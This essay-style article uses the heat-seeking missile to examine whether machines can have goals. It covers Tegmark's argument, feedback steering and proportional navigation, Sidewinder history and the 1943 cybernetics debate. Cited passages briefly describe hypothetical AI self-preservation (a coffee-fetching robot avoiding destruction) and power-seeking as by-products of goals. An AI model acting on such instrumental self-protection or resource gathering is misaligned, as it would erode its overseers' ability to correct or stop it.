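# Heat-seeking missiles as simple examples of goal-oriented machine behaviour

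## The heat-seeking missile in the debate on machine goals

A heat-seeking missile uses a sensor to detect the infrared radiation, or heat, that an aircraft's engine gives off. It steers by the sensor's signal, so when the aircraft turns, the missile turns after it. Hardly anyone thinks the missile feels anything, so some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to show that a machine can have a goal without being conscious. The founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, had already made a similar point in 1943 with a target-seeking torpedo.

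Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, uses the example in *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a list of common mistakes on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded in 2014 to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies. One of the mistakes is that machines cannot have goals. Tegmark answers that they obviously can, in the narrow sense that they exhibit goal-oriented behaviour, and that a heat-seeking missile's behaviour is "most economically explained as a goal to hit a target". If a machine threatens you, he argues, its goals in this narrow sense are what trouble you, whether or not it experiences a sense of purpose. He adds that if such a missile were chasing you, you would probably not exclaim, "I'm not worried, because machines can't have goals!"

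The passage also appears almost word for word in the first chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's (2017) book on the future of AI. The sentence about the missile is identical, and the surrounding text differs only in a corrected verb and some punctuation. He returns to the missile in the seventh chapter, on goals, where he remarks that a person being chased by the missile does not really care whether it has consciousness or feelings. The Future of Life Institute uses the passage a second time in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, its general introduction to the subject.

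### Why Tegmark needed an example

Tegmark was writing against newspaper articles that show a picture of an armed robot and warn that machines may become conscious or evil and rise up. He thinks such articles combine three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots. Whether it feels like anything to be a driverless car is an interesting mystery, he says, but the answer makes no difference to a pedestrian the car hits. He also argues that we should fear machines' competence rather than evil intent. People who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam do not hate ants, but the anthill is in the way of their project and they are much better than the ants at getting what they want.

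This second argument depends on machines having goals of some kind, because a machine without goals could not have goals that conflict with ours, however capable it became. The missile example is meant for readers who would otherwise reject this step because they think only conscious beings can have goals.

The same point matters beyond Tegmark's book. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, then listed the weaknesses she saw in it. The argument's first premise is that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed". She reports reasons to expect this, including that goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance economically, and that training may produce goal-directed systems even when nobody intends it. If the word "goal" cannot properly apply to a machine, the argument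 fails at this first premise, or at least needs new wording.

### Design and behaviour

Almost everything people make serves some goal, so Tegmark separates goal-oriented design from goal-oriented behaviour. His example of mere design is a highway. It "merely sits there", but the most economical explanation of why it exists is that somebody designed it to let people travel. Engineers built the missile for a purpose too, but it also acts once it is in the air, and the goal helps to explain what it does from one moment to the next. The plans or the landscape explain why a highway bends to the left, while the aircraft's movements can explain why the missile has just turned left.

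Tegmark's glossary in *Life 3.0* defines goal-oriented behaviour as "Behavior more easily explained via its effect than via its cause", and having a goal as exhibiting such behaviour. For the missile, an explanation by cause would run from the heat on the sensor to a signal, then to the steering surfaces, and then to the new course. An explanation by effect is shorter: the missile turned left because a left turn brings it closer to hitting the aircraft. Both explanations may be true at once, but the behaviour is goal-oriented if the explanation by effect is easier.

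Tegmark illustrates the comparison with a soccer match. When a player kicks the winning goal, Newton's laws of motion give the simplest account of the ball, which reacts to the kick. The player's behaviour could in principle be described as a great many atoms pushing each other around, but it is explained far more simply by saying that she is trying to raise her team's score. Tegmark groups the missile with the player, although it is manufactured like the ball.

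Tegmark applies the word to more than machines, and he finds the ultimate roots of goal-oriented behaviour in physical laws. A ray of light bends when it enters water because it takes the path with the shortest travel time, which is known as Fermat's principle. A lifeguard who wants to reach a swimmer quickly takes a similar path, running a bit further along the beach because she is faster there than in the water. Tegmark then traces goal-oriented behaviour from physics to living things, which evolution shaped for replication, and to the devices they build. Devices can have almost any goal, including opposite ones. Stoves heat food and refrigerators cool it, and although chess programs usually play to win, some compete at losing.

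Tegmark invites readers who are uncomfortable saying that an unconscious missile has a goal to read "purpose" instead for the time being. His glossary defines "purpose" more broadly, since a thing has a purpose if it serves anybody's goals, its own or another's, as a highway does. The substitute may be easier to accept, but it obscures the distinction he draws on the same page between the highway and the missile.

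### The terms

Much of the disagreement about machine goals is about what "goal" means. In *What Does AI Want?*, a critique of fears of AI domination, Boudry complains that the word is used for two very different concepts.

A *goal*, in the everyday sense, is an outcome that someone aims at. A woman who walks to the shop for milk has the goal of getting milk. She wants the milk, she can picture having it, she knows what she is doing, and her steps take her to the shop. The dispute is about how many of these conditions can be missing before the word "goal" is no longer appropriate.

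*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that tends to reach a certain outcome from varied starting points and despite disturbances. A dog that hears its dinner will get to the bowl from the garden or from upstairs, and will go round a chair left in its way. The soccer ball doesn't behave like this, because if a gust of wind blows it away from the net, it can't correct its course. This definition concerns what a thing does, whereas Tegmark's definition of goal-oriented behaviour concerns how we can most easily explain it. The two definitions often cover the same cases, but not necessarily always. For example, Tegmark counts a mousetrap among the machines with goals, but it snaps shut in the same way whether a mouse or a person's toe sets it off.

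A *goal in the narrow sense* is a goal that we ascribe to something only because its behaviour is goal-directed, without claiming that it is conscious or feels a purpose. For example, some robotic vacuum cleaners return to their charging station from anywhere in the flat when the battery runs low. An owner can say that the machine is trying to get home without believing that it feels any desire to be there.

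A *derived goal* is one that we credit to a device only because its makers or users have it. If a clock has the goal of keeping time, that is only because people want to know the time. The line between derived goals and a machine's own goals is less clear with more capable machines. Tegmark imagines a robotic assistant with no goals of its own, whose owner asks it to cook an Italian dinner. He says the original goal was the owner's, but the robot adopted it on request and then broke it into subgoals "of its own", from paying the cashier to grating the Parmesan.

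*General agency*, finally, is the capacity to pursue many different goals by many different means, using a model of the world to choose among them. Tegmark's closest term is general intelligence. His example is a healthy child, who with enough training can get fairly good at any game, language, sport or vocation. He contrasts the child with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could not have beaten a four-year-old at tic-tac-toe. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* makes a related distinction. It treats gathering power and resources as a likely consequence of goal-directed behaviour, not its defining feature, because power and resources help with a wide variety of goals.

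### The argument in four steps

Tegmark's passage is only a few sentences long and he does not number its parts. Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The missile corrects its course so as to reach a target.
2. A goal is the most economical explanation of such behaviour.
3. Anything whose behaviour a goal explains best in this way has a goal in the narrow sense.
4. Goals in the narrow sense are enough to make a machine dangerous to people whose interests conflict with them, whether or not the machine is conscious.

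These are different kinds of claims, and one could accept some while rejecting others. Step 1 is about engineering, and anyone can check it against how such missiles work. Step 2 compares two explanations, so it depends on what we count as economical and on which rival explanation we consider. An engineer who has the wiring diagram and a pilot being chased by the missile may find different explanations easier to use.

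Step 3 is close to a definition. Tegmark says he does not claim that the definitions in his glossary are better than anyone else's and only wants to avoid confusion. On his view, then, someone who reserves "goal" for conscious beings is not making a factual mistake, and their disagreement with him would be about which usage is more helpful.

The argument about AI depends on step 4, which goes slightly beyond his wording. He writes about what troubles a person who already feels threatened, whereas step 4 is a claim about what is enough to make the threat real. This stronger claim is a fair reading, since he uses the missile to support a warning about superintelligent machines. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with a robot on its way to fetch coffee. The robot doesn't need to fear death to avoid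 a truck, as long as it is smart enough to notice that nobody gets the coffee if it is destroyed. This requires the robot to foresee something about itself, an ability that isn't part of step 1's description of the missile.

### Why a missile and not a thermostat

A household thermostat would have been a more familiar example than the heat-seeking missile. It switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, in January as well as in October, and even after somebody has left a window open. This behaviour is goal-directed by the definition above. Tegmark's harmless examples are machines on about this scale, such as dishwashers and clocks.

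A thermostat stays on the wall, and people notice only a click and, some time later, a warmer room, whereas an onlooker can watch a missile's path bend each time the aircraft changes direction. We are used to seeing animals do this, as when a dog chases a rabbit, and we describe it almost without thinking in terms of what the animal is after. The aircraft can also try to escape, which a room temperature cannot, so either the missile or the aircraft succeeds at the other's expense.

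The other difference is that the missile can kill the person who is thinking about it. Tegmark's other examples of machines whose goals conflict with ours are milder. *Friendly AI*, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 as an excerpt from the book, advises readers who want to experience a machine's goals trumping their own to download a strong chess engine and try to beat it. They will lose every time, but losing does them no harm. His mousetrap can injure a toe, but it does not pursue anyone. The missile does both, and by making the reader its target, Tegmark changes the question from what the machine feels to what it will do next.

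The missile is still no better an example than the thermostat for the first three steps. A thermostat corrects the temperature much as a missile corrects its course, so if one has a goal in the narrow sense, it is hard to see why the other would not. The two devices differ only at step 4, since few people have interests that a thermostat could seriously damage.

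## How a heat-seeking missile steers by feedback

Tegmark's argument begins with the engineering claim that the missile corrects its course to reach a target. It does this by *negative feedback*, in which a system measures the gap between its present state and a target state and acts to reduce it. A thermostat works the same way, but a missile's target moves, so it matters a good deal which gap the missile measures.

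### Once round the loop

The missile has an infrared sensor, called the seeker, at its front. An aircraft's engine stands out against the cold sky, so the seeker can detect the direction of the heat, but it does not measure the distance to the source.

The guidance system turns the seeker's reading into an *error signal*, the measured gap that a feedback system acts on. In the simplest arrangement, the gap is the angle between the missile's heading and the direction of the heat. Suppose the heat is ten degrees to the left. The error signal tilts the fins, and the air pushing on them turns the missile left. The heat is now only six degrees to the left. The seeker measures the smaller angle, the fins tilt less, and the process repeats until the angle is close to zero or the aircraft moves and widens it again.

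The fins change the seeker's next reading only by turning the whole missile relative to the aircraft, so part of the feedback loop lies outside the machine. Staddon's *Direct Orientation and Feedback*, a textbook chapter on how animals find their way towards or away from things, draws the loop in two halves for this reason. The half in the animal links what it senses to how it turns, and the half in the environment links how it has turned to what it senses next.

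Staddon's example is a pill-bug heading for a light. The bug turns towards the side where its eye receives more light and stops turning when both eyes receive the same amount. In his model the rate of turning is a constant, k, times the error, so the bug turns fast when it is far off course and slowly when it is nearly right. The error falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after a time of 1/k, and to about 14 per cent after twice that time. The bug's final heading does not depend on k. When experimenters immobilised or amputated legs of animals that steer this way, the animals turned more slowly but still ended up facing the right way. A missile with a sluggish fin would also reach the correct heading, as long as it had time to finish the turn.

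### Open and closed loops

A cannonball has no such feedback loop. A good gunner allows for the wind and aims ahead of a moving ship, but if the ship turns after the shot, the ball lands where the ship would have been. This is *open-loop behaviour*, because no signal from the target corrects the course set in advance. Engineers call the missile's behaviour *closed-loop* because the result of each action becomes the next input.

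Some animals use both guided and unguided movements. Staddon reports that the praying mantis uses visual feedback to line itself up with its prey, but its strike is unguided. If the mantis's built-in aim is slightly off, each strike misses by the same amount and practice does not help. The unguided strike has presumably persisted because waiting for feedback slows any movement down.

Experimenters can also open a loop that is normally closed. If an animal that steers by balancing the light on its two eyes is blinded in one eye and placed under even light from above, it walks in circles. Its turning mechanism still works, but turning no longer changes the light reaching the good eye, so the error never shrinks.

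A missile that steers to a fixed location is an intermediate case between the cannonball and the heat-seeker. Naval Gazing's *Missile Guidance* (2021), an introduction for general readers, distinguishes weapons that steer to a specific place from those that steer to a specific thing. A long-range missile may add up all its accelerations since launch to work out where it is, then correct its course. This feedback can bring the missile back on course after a disturbance, but the loop is open with respect to the target because the corrections concern only the missile's own position. If the target has driven away, the missile will arrive accurately at the place where the target used to be. A heat-seeker needs no coordinates because it steers by energy that the target gives off, and *Missile Guidance* notes that such homing systems become more accurate as they get closer.

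### The first heat-seekers

German researchers designed several infrared guidance systems during the Second World War, but the war ended before they fitted the most advanced one to a missile. In 1945, government researchers in the United States built Felix, a guided bomb that steered towards hot targets such as blast furnaces, but the armed forces never used it in combat.

The best-known early heat-seeking missile is the Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile that William McLean began developing in 1946 at the Naval Ordnance Test Station in China Lake, California. He named it after a rattlesnake that finds warm-blooded prey with heat-sensing organs. Invention & Technology's *Sidewinder* reports that the Navy had not asked for the missile and the Air Force did not want it. McLean's small team produced a simple, inexpensive weapon where larger and richer teams had failed, and the article credits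 technical creativity in the right environment. The missile received no official funding until 1951. It may have cost more than its reputation suggests. Defense Media Network quotes people who worked on the Sparrow, a missile that Washington did commission, complaining that nobody had counted the money spent in various ways at China Lake.

Accounts of the first success also differ. On 11 September 1953 the team fired a Sidewinder at a pilotless Hellcat, an old propeller-driven fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *September 11, 1953* reports that the missile destroyed the aircraft, but This Day in Aviation's *11 September 1953* reports that it passed within two feet and puts "hit" in quotation marks. Defense Media Network dates the first successful launch to January 1954, when a Sidewinder damaged a pilotless bomber.

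Smithsonian Magazine's *Sidewinder* recounts that in May 1956 the Navy's Sidewinder competed in a shoot-off against the radar-guided Falcon, developed by a large engineering group at Hughes Aircraft. The Sidewinder entered Navy service that year. In September 1958 Taiwanese pilots used it to shoot down Chinese fighters, the first time an air-to-air missile had brought down an aircraft in combat. These early models could follow only the very hot exhaust of an engine, so the pilot had to fire from behind. Later models could also detect the heat of an aircraft's skin, warmed by friction with the air.

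### Pointing at the target

The loop described above steers the missile towards the target's current position. This rule is called *pure pursuit*, and a dog follows it when it runs straight at a hare. The French mathematician Pierre Bouguer worked out the curve that the pursuer follows in a 1732 article about one ship chasing another.

A hare starts 10 units east of a dog and runs north at speed 1. The dog runs at speed 2 and always heads for the hare. At first the dog runs due east, but as the hare moves, the dog's path bends north until the dog is running almost directly behind the hare.

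We can find how long the chase lasts without working out the curve. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the dog's heading and north; c starts at 0 and rises towards 1. The dog closes the gap at speed 2 while the hare widens it at speed c, so the gap shrinks at a rate of 2 − c. The dog also moves north at speed 2c. Let T be the length of the chase and C the total of c over that time (its integral). The gap shrinks from 10 to 0, so 2T − C = 10. The dog finishes as far north as the hare, which has run T units, so 2C = T. Substituting C = T/2 into the first equation gives 1.5T = 10, so T is about 6.7.

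In *The dog-and-rabbit chase problem as an exercise in introductory kinematics*, Chashchina and Silagadze (2007) give the general formula for how long the chase lasts, T = LV/(V² − u²), where L is the initial gap, V the pursuer's speed and u the quarry's speed. They also show that if the two are equally fast, the dog never catches the hare, and in a chase that starts like ours it ends up trailing about 5 units behind, half the original gap.

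### Heading the target off

The dog would do better to run to a point ahead of the hare. If it runs 30 degrees north of east from the start, half of its speed carries it north, which matches the hare's speed. Its eastward speed of about 1.73 closes the gap, so it catches the hare after 10/1.73, or about 5.8 time units. It runs about 11.5 units instead of 13.3.

Throughout this second chase the hare stays due east of the dog. The *line of sight*, the straight line from the pursuer to its target, gets shorter but never rotates. Sailors use the same fact to avoid accidents. If another ship stays on the same compass bearing while the distance shrinks, the two ships will collide unless one of them changes course or speed. FindLaw's *Risk of collision* reproduces the American rule, under which sailors must assume a risk of collision if the bearing of an approaching vessel "does not appreciably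 change". Because ships have length and width, a risk may remain even when the bearing does change, particularly with a very large vessel or at close range, and the rule covers this case too.

The weakness of a fixed lead is that somebody has to choose the angle. Thirty degrees is right only because the hare runs at half the dog's speed and at right angles to the first line of sight. If the hare ran at 60% of the dog's speed, the dog would need a lead of about 37 degrees. According to *Gravity and active acceleration limit the ability of killer flies*, a study of small flies that catch other insects in the air, a pursuer with the wrong fixed lead will miss on its first pass. A fly that hunts many kinds of prey is unlikely to have the size and speed information it needs to choose the right lead.

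*Proportional navigation* avoids this difficulty by turning the pursuer in the same direction as the line of sight is rotating, at a rate proportional to that rotation. If the hare drifts north in the dog's view, the dog turns north, faster than the hare is drifting. As the dog aims further ahead of the hare, the drift slows. When the drift stops, the dog stops turning and, by the sailors' rule, is on a collision course.

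Suppose the dog starts by facing the hare directly and turns three times as fast as the line of sight rotates. Its lead grows from zero to about 29 degrees, and it catches the hare after about 6.0 time units, nearly as soon as the dog that had the perfect lead from the beginning. It does this without being told the hare's speed or distance, or working out either.

Brighton and Taylor (2019) point out in *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit* that with a multiplier of one, the pursuer turns exactly as fast as the line of sight and so keeps its starting angle to the target. A dog that began by facing the hare would keep facing it, which is pure pursuit. With a larger multiplier, the dog heads the hare off.

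The Sidewinder used proportional navigation from its early versions, and peregrine falcons follow the same steering law in level flight. The pursuer only needs to measure how fast its line of sight to the target is rotating. It doesn't need to forecast the target's path, although to an onlooker it seems to work out where the target is going and get there first. Brighton and Taylor write that the rotation of the line of sight gives a prediction of how the pursuer's angle to its target is changing. That is reasonable, since any rate of change is some guide to the next moment, but it is much less than predicting the target's path.

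In pure pursuit, the missile's error signal measures the angle between its heading and the target. In proportional navigation, it measures the rotation of the line of sight. Neither signal measures the distance to the aircraft, which shrinks because the feedback loop keeps the fast missile on a collision course.

### When the hare turns

So far the hare has run in a straight line, which favours a dog with a preset course. Suppose the hare instead doubles back at time 3 and runs south at the same speed. A dog that set off at 30 degrees and never corrects its course will get no closer than 3.6 units. It reaches the hare's original line when it would have caught the hare, but the hare is now more than 5 units south of the dog.

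The table compares this dog with two that use feedback. For simplicity, the dog using proportional navigation also starts with a 30-degree lead and turns three times as fast as the line of sight rotates.

| The dog's rule | Hare runs straight | Hare doubles back at time 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Preset course, 30 degrees | caught at 5.8 | never caught |
| Pure pursuit | caught at 6.7 | caught at 5.4 |
| Proportional navigation | caught at 5.8 | caught at 6.1 |

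When the hare reverses, its line of sight from the third dog starts to rotate southwards. The dog turns south too, and keeps turning until it is heading for a point ahead on the hare's new path. It is following the same rule as before, so it needs no separate instruction for reversals.

Pure pursuit does best in the second case because the dog was lagging behind the hare, and the hare has run back towards it. In general, a dog that aims ahead of the hare has more to correct when the hare turns round. Brighton and Taylor found something similar in Harris' hawks. They filmed five hawks in 50 flights after a lure that they towed round a randomised zigzag course. The model that best balanced accuracy and simplicity combined proportional navigation, at a low multiplier, with a tendency to turn towards the target. This mixture favours tail-chasing, and they argue that it suits birds that hunt dodging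 animals through undergrowth.

Pure pursuit also guarantees that the dog will catch the hare, if the dog can turn as sharply as it needs to and doesn't get tired. The dog runs straight at the hare at speed 2, and the hare can run directly away at no more than speed 1, so the gap shrinks by at least 1 unit in every unit of time. The dog will therefore catch the hare within 10 time units, however the hare dodges. A real missile has no such guarantee, because there is a limit to how sharply it can turn and its fuel runs out.

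A dog that follows either feedback rule therefore behaves in a goal-directed way, whereas the preset course leads to the hare only if everything goes as expected.

### Delay and overcorrection

Feedback can also make a course worse if the corrections are too large. Suppose a missile is heading 10 degrees too far to the right and makes one correction per second. If each correction removes half of the error, the error falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and soon almost to zero. If each correction is one and a half times the error, the missile swings to 5 degrees left, then 2.5 right, and settles after a few more swings. If each correction is twice the error, the missile swings between 10 degrees right and 10 degrees left for ever. If each correction is more than twice the error, every swing is wider than the last.

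Delay has a similar effect even when the corrections are the right size. Suppose each correction equals the whole error, which should remove it in one step, but the missile acts on a reading that is one second old. The first correction brings it onto the right heading. The next still responds to the old reading of 10 degrees and pushes the missile 10 degrees to the left. It then turns back, overshoots to the right for the same reason, and never settles. In this example, making each correction half as large solves the problem. The same thing happens in a shower with a long pipe if you turn the tap further while the water is still cold and get scalded half a minute later. Waiting before you turn the tap again usually prevents this.

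Staddon explains that when a feedback system's response lags half a cycle behind a target moving from side to side, the system pushes hardest in exactly the wrong direction. Negative feedback has then become positive feedback, which enlarges errors. Weight adds to the problem because a heavy body keeps swinging after the force that turned it has stopped. Animals that track fast-moving objects often show oscillations that gradually die away, because they have to move the mass of a head or a whole body.

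The designer therefore has to compromise, because strong corrections keep the remaining error small when the target moves but make the loop more likely to overshoot. According to Staddon, one advantage of explaining behaviour by feedback is that the same equations describe both how a system reaches its target and when it will swing back and forth and miss.

### What an early seeker contains

An early heat-seeking missile has one signal for the direction of the heat and another for how that direction is changing. The second signal moves the fins. We might say that the first represents where the target is, in the modest sense that it varies with the target's direction and the missile steers by it. Little else in the device seems to represent anything.

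The missile has no concept of an aircraft. Anything hot enough in front of the seeker produces the same kind of signal, and some early seekers followed the sun. The pilot chose the target by pointing the missile at it before firing, so only the pilot knew it was an enemy aircraft.

The missile also has no map. Unlike the long-range missile, which keeps a running estimate of its position by adding up its accelerations, the heat-seeker has no record of where it is, where it came from or what lies below. The dog that used proportional navigation didn't need this information either.

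The missile also has no plan, although its path looks planned. Planning would involve considering future moves, and perhaps comparing different ways of making them. The early seeker compares the heat's current direction with its direction a moment ago and sets the fins accordingly. Two missiles with the same signals would move their fins in the same way, even if one was about to hit its target and the other was miles away.

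Finally, the missile has no stored picture of success. The target state in its loop is a line of sight that doesn't rotate, and nothing in the missile has to represent this state, because without rotation there is no signal to turn the fins. The line of sight can be steady when the aircraft is far away as well as when the missile is about to strike it. A separate device, the fuze, detonates the warhead when the target is near. According to This Day in Aviation, the Sidewinder passed within two feet of the Hellcat in 1953. The people at China Lake could call that a hit, but the missile's guidance circuits had no way to distinguish a hit from a miss.

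Some later seekers form an infrared picture of the scene, so a computer can pick out shapes and compare them with stored information about what aircraft look like. Such a seeker can follow a patch because of its shape, not only because it is the hottest thing in view. Naval Gazing reports that some modern seekers can find their targets after launch, whereas the early Sidewinder relied on the pilot to find the target. A seeker with stored shapes can reasonably be said to represent aircraft as a kind of thing, or at least to represent their appearance. The rest of the loop has changed much less, since the missile still needs to get a direction from the picture before it can steer.

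## Purpose defined as negative feedback

About ten years before the Sidewinder first reached its target, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* that negative feedback gives some machines a purpose. Teleology is the explanation of things by the ends they serve. They argued that only some machines are "intrinsically purposeful", and their example was a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. The article became one of the founding texts of cybernetics.

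### From anti-aircraft guns to purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, and Julian Bigelow, an engineer, had been working on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to reach an aircraft, so the gunners have to aim at where the aircraft will be by then. Wiener and Bigelow tried to build a predictor, a device that would forecast this position from the aircraft's path so far. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as the reduction of a gap, in this case between the aircraft and the exploding shells. A single shell cannot reduce this gap because its flight is open-loop, meaning that its course is not corrected after firing. The loop closes only if a person or device uses the miss to aim the next shot.

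According to *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback in *The Things We Do*, the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth learned a good deal about self-regulation in living things by working with Walter Cannon at Harvard. Cannon studied how the body keeps its temperature and blood pressure steady. The chapter credits Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with the first clear link between animal behaviour and the feedback systems that engineers design.

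Rosenblueth and colleagues' most vivid evidence for a link between purpose and feedback comes from patients with a diseased cerebellum, a part at the back of the brain. When such a patient tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. A light-seeking machine that overcorrects swings in the same way and misses the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The likeness is striking, but it shows only that some purposeful movements depend on feedback, not that purpose consists in feedback.

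### How they classified behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues studied objects from the outside, comparing what goes in with what comes out and ignoring the structure in between. They defined behaviour as any change in an object with respect to its surroundings. Because this covers almost everything that happens, they divided behaviour into classes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first classifies behaviour by the source of its energy. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. The paper also counts a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the bird controls the energy of the air without supplying it.

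"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, this is presumably contact with the ship. The paper admits that "may be interpreted" is vague but argues that the concept of purpose is too useful to give up. When we decide to drink from a glass of water, it argues, we choose the purpose, and our muscles carry it out without our choosing which ones contract, by how much or in what order.

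"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses feedback from the goal. A snake's strike at a frog, like a mantis's strike at its prey, is unguided once it begins, so it is purposeful but not teleological. Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object heads for where its target will be.

| Example | Place in the classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
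| Roulette wheel | Not purposeful | Its makers designed it precisely to have no purpose in its movements |
| Clock | Not purposeful | It runs in an orderly way, but towards no final condition |
| Gun | Not purposeful | People can use it for a purpose, but it fires just as well at random |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Purposeful, with feedback | Signals from the target correct its course |
| Amoeba | Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | It follows a source without anticipating where the source will go |
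| Cat chasing a mouse | Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | It runs towards the mouse's future position |

Some of these classifications are doubtful. A roulette wheel gets all its energy from the croupier's hand, so strictly its behaviour is passive and the question of purpose should not arise. A clock is active because it has a spring or a battery, but Rosenblueth and colleagues call its class of behaviour "random", a label that does not suit a clock. Tegmark, by contrast, counts clocks among the machines that have goals.

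It is difficult to see why "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts some machines as purposeful but not a well-aimed gun. The paper states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, since signals from the goal have to direct it at some time. Yet it also counts as purposeful a machine that somebody has set to strike a lamp, even if the machine is insensitive to light. Signals from the lamp may have reached the person who set the machine, but none reached the machine, and the same is true of a gun and the person who aims it.

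A heat-seeking missile is classed with the amoeba, as non-predictive, if it uses pure pursuit, and with the cat, as predictive, if it uses proportional navigation. Proportional navigation does not forecast the aircraft's path, but the method of classification cannot take this into account because it ignores the inside of an object. "Predictive" therefore describes only the missile's path.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also ranked predictions by order. The cat has to anticipate one path, whereas someone throwing a stone at a moving target has to anticipate both the stone's path and the target's. Shooting a bow and arrow requires a higher order still. They thought other mammals might be limited to the low orders, and that this might be part of what separates them from humans.

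### No causes in the future

Many scientists distrusted teleology because it seemed to put causes after their effects. If we say a torpedo turned left in order to hit a ship, the hit appears to explain the turn, although the turn came first. If the torpedo misses, the supposed cause never happens.

In a feedback loop every cause comes before its effect. The torpedo turns because of a signal it has just received, which depended on where the ship was at that moment. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes this as circular causation, in which present causes have present effects. Rosenblueth and colleagues were more cautious and offered no new theory of causes. They wrote that purposefulness, as they defined it, was independent of causality, and that people had rejected the useful concept of purpose along with the idea of causes in the future. A teleological system in their sense can be completely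 deterministic.

*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* reaches a similar position by starting from Aristotle's "final cause", the end for which something happens. It divides the final cause into two components, one of which is consistent with the rules of science, and connects that component to the negative feedback loop.

This part of the 1943 argument works for the torpedo and the missile, because we can explain why each one turns without referring to a future event. A critic could accept this and still deny that the feedback loop produces anything we should call purpose.

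### The car that follows a man

In October 1950, *Philosophy of Science*, the journal that had published the article, printed a criticism of it by Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University. The same issue included a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener and a rejoinder by Taylor.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought that the definitions were too broad. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, he noted, a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. The definition of a goal is also too broad. A candle is active because it burns its own wax, and it ends up in a definite spatial relation to the candlestick. The definition allows us to interpret this relation as the candle's goal.

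Teleological behaviour can be identified by its use of feedback. A burning candle doesn't qualify, because nothing measures its height and adjusts the flame to suit, so no error signal controls the burning. When behaviour lacks feedback, calling it purposeful still depends entirely on how we "may" interpret it.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to a critic of their article with the example of a car that follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if it were guided by mechanical sense organs and controls instead of by a human driver. *The Engineering of Purpose* uses this reply as an epigraph.

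Whether a driver or a mechanism is steering the car matters little to the man on the road, and Tegmark makes a similar point about a person chased by a missile. But the two cars might behave differently in other circumstances. The driver might brake if he recognised the man as his brother, or wait until there were no witnesses, while a simple mechanism would carry on. Even if the cars behaved identically, one could still say that only one of them contains somebody who wants the man dead. Taylor's rejoinder made purpose depend on an agent's desires and beliefs. On this account, the driver has a purpose because he wants to hit the man and believes that steering towards him will do it, while the mechanism has neither the desire nor the belief.

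Desires and beliefs also help with Taylor's other main objection, that the 1943 definition cannot handle a goal that does not exist. Suppose a woman searches her desk for a letter that her brother burnt last year. Her search has a purpose, but no signals can come from the letter, and she cannot reach a final condition in which she is holding it. If purpose depends on desire and belief, her search still counts as purposeful, because she wants the letter and believes it is in the desk.

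A defender of the feedback definition could answer that the goal is in the woman's head. She remembers what the letter looks like, compares each paper with her memory, and keeps searching while they differ. This is a good account of her search, but it no longer treats purpose as something we can study from the outside. An early heat-seeking missile also has no stored picture of its target, so this account would not cover it.

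### Serving a purpose and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in a 1953 critique of cybernetics that its founders had confused serving a purpose with having one. A hammer serves the carpenter's purpose and has none of its own. Jonas thought that feedback made no difference to this, so a torpedo's goal would be derived from the people who fire it. Living things are different, in his view, because they have needs. An animal has to keep taking in food and air to exist, so it has a stake in what happens, whereas a machine goes on existing when somebody switches it off.

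Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reports that Rosenblueth and Wiener had already pointed out that someone might design a weapon whose workings, contrary to the designer's intentions, direct it to kill innocent victims. The weapon cannot have derived this goal from the designer, who doesn't want these people dead. Tugby adds that even a system that came about by accident could arguably be goal-directed if its parts had the right organisation. He also notes that appealing to designers' intentions doesn't help to explain purpose in mechanical terms, because an intention is itself a kind of purpose.

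Jonas had no such hope, so the last point would not have troubled him. He could also say that the misdirected weapon has no purpose of its own, even when it serves nobody else's, because nothing matters to it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had written that no qualitative difference between machines and organisms had yet appeared, but they were comparing behaviour, and Jonas had in mind a difference that is not behavioural. The weapon shows that a device can be directed at an outcome nobody intended, which is enough for a goal in the narrow sense. Jonas's argument is effective against the stronger claim that such a device has a purpose as an animal does.

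### The cat at the empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler, an American philosopher, returned to the problem of missing goals in a 1959 article and again in a 1963 book. Tugby retells an example from the book in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. If behaviour counts as goal-directed only when the goal is reached, this cat had no goal. If we drop that condition, it is unclear which goal the cat had. Its crouching is consistent with trying to catch either a mouse or a bird, and we can't use the outcome to decide between them because the cat catches neither.

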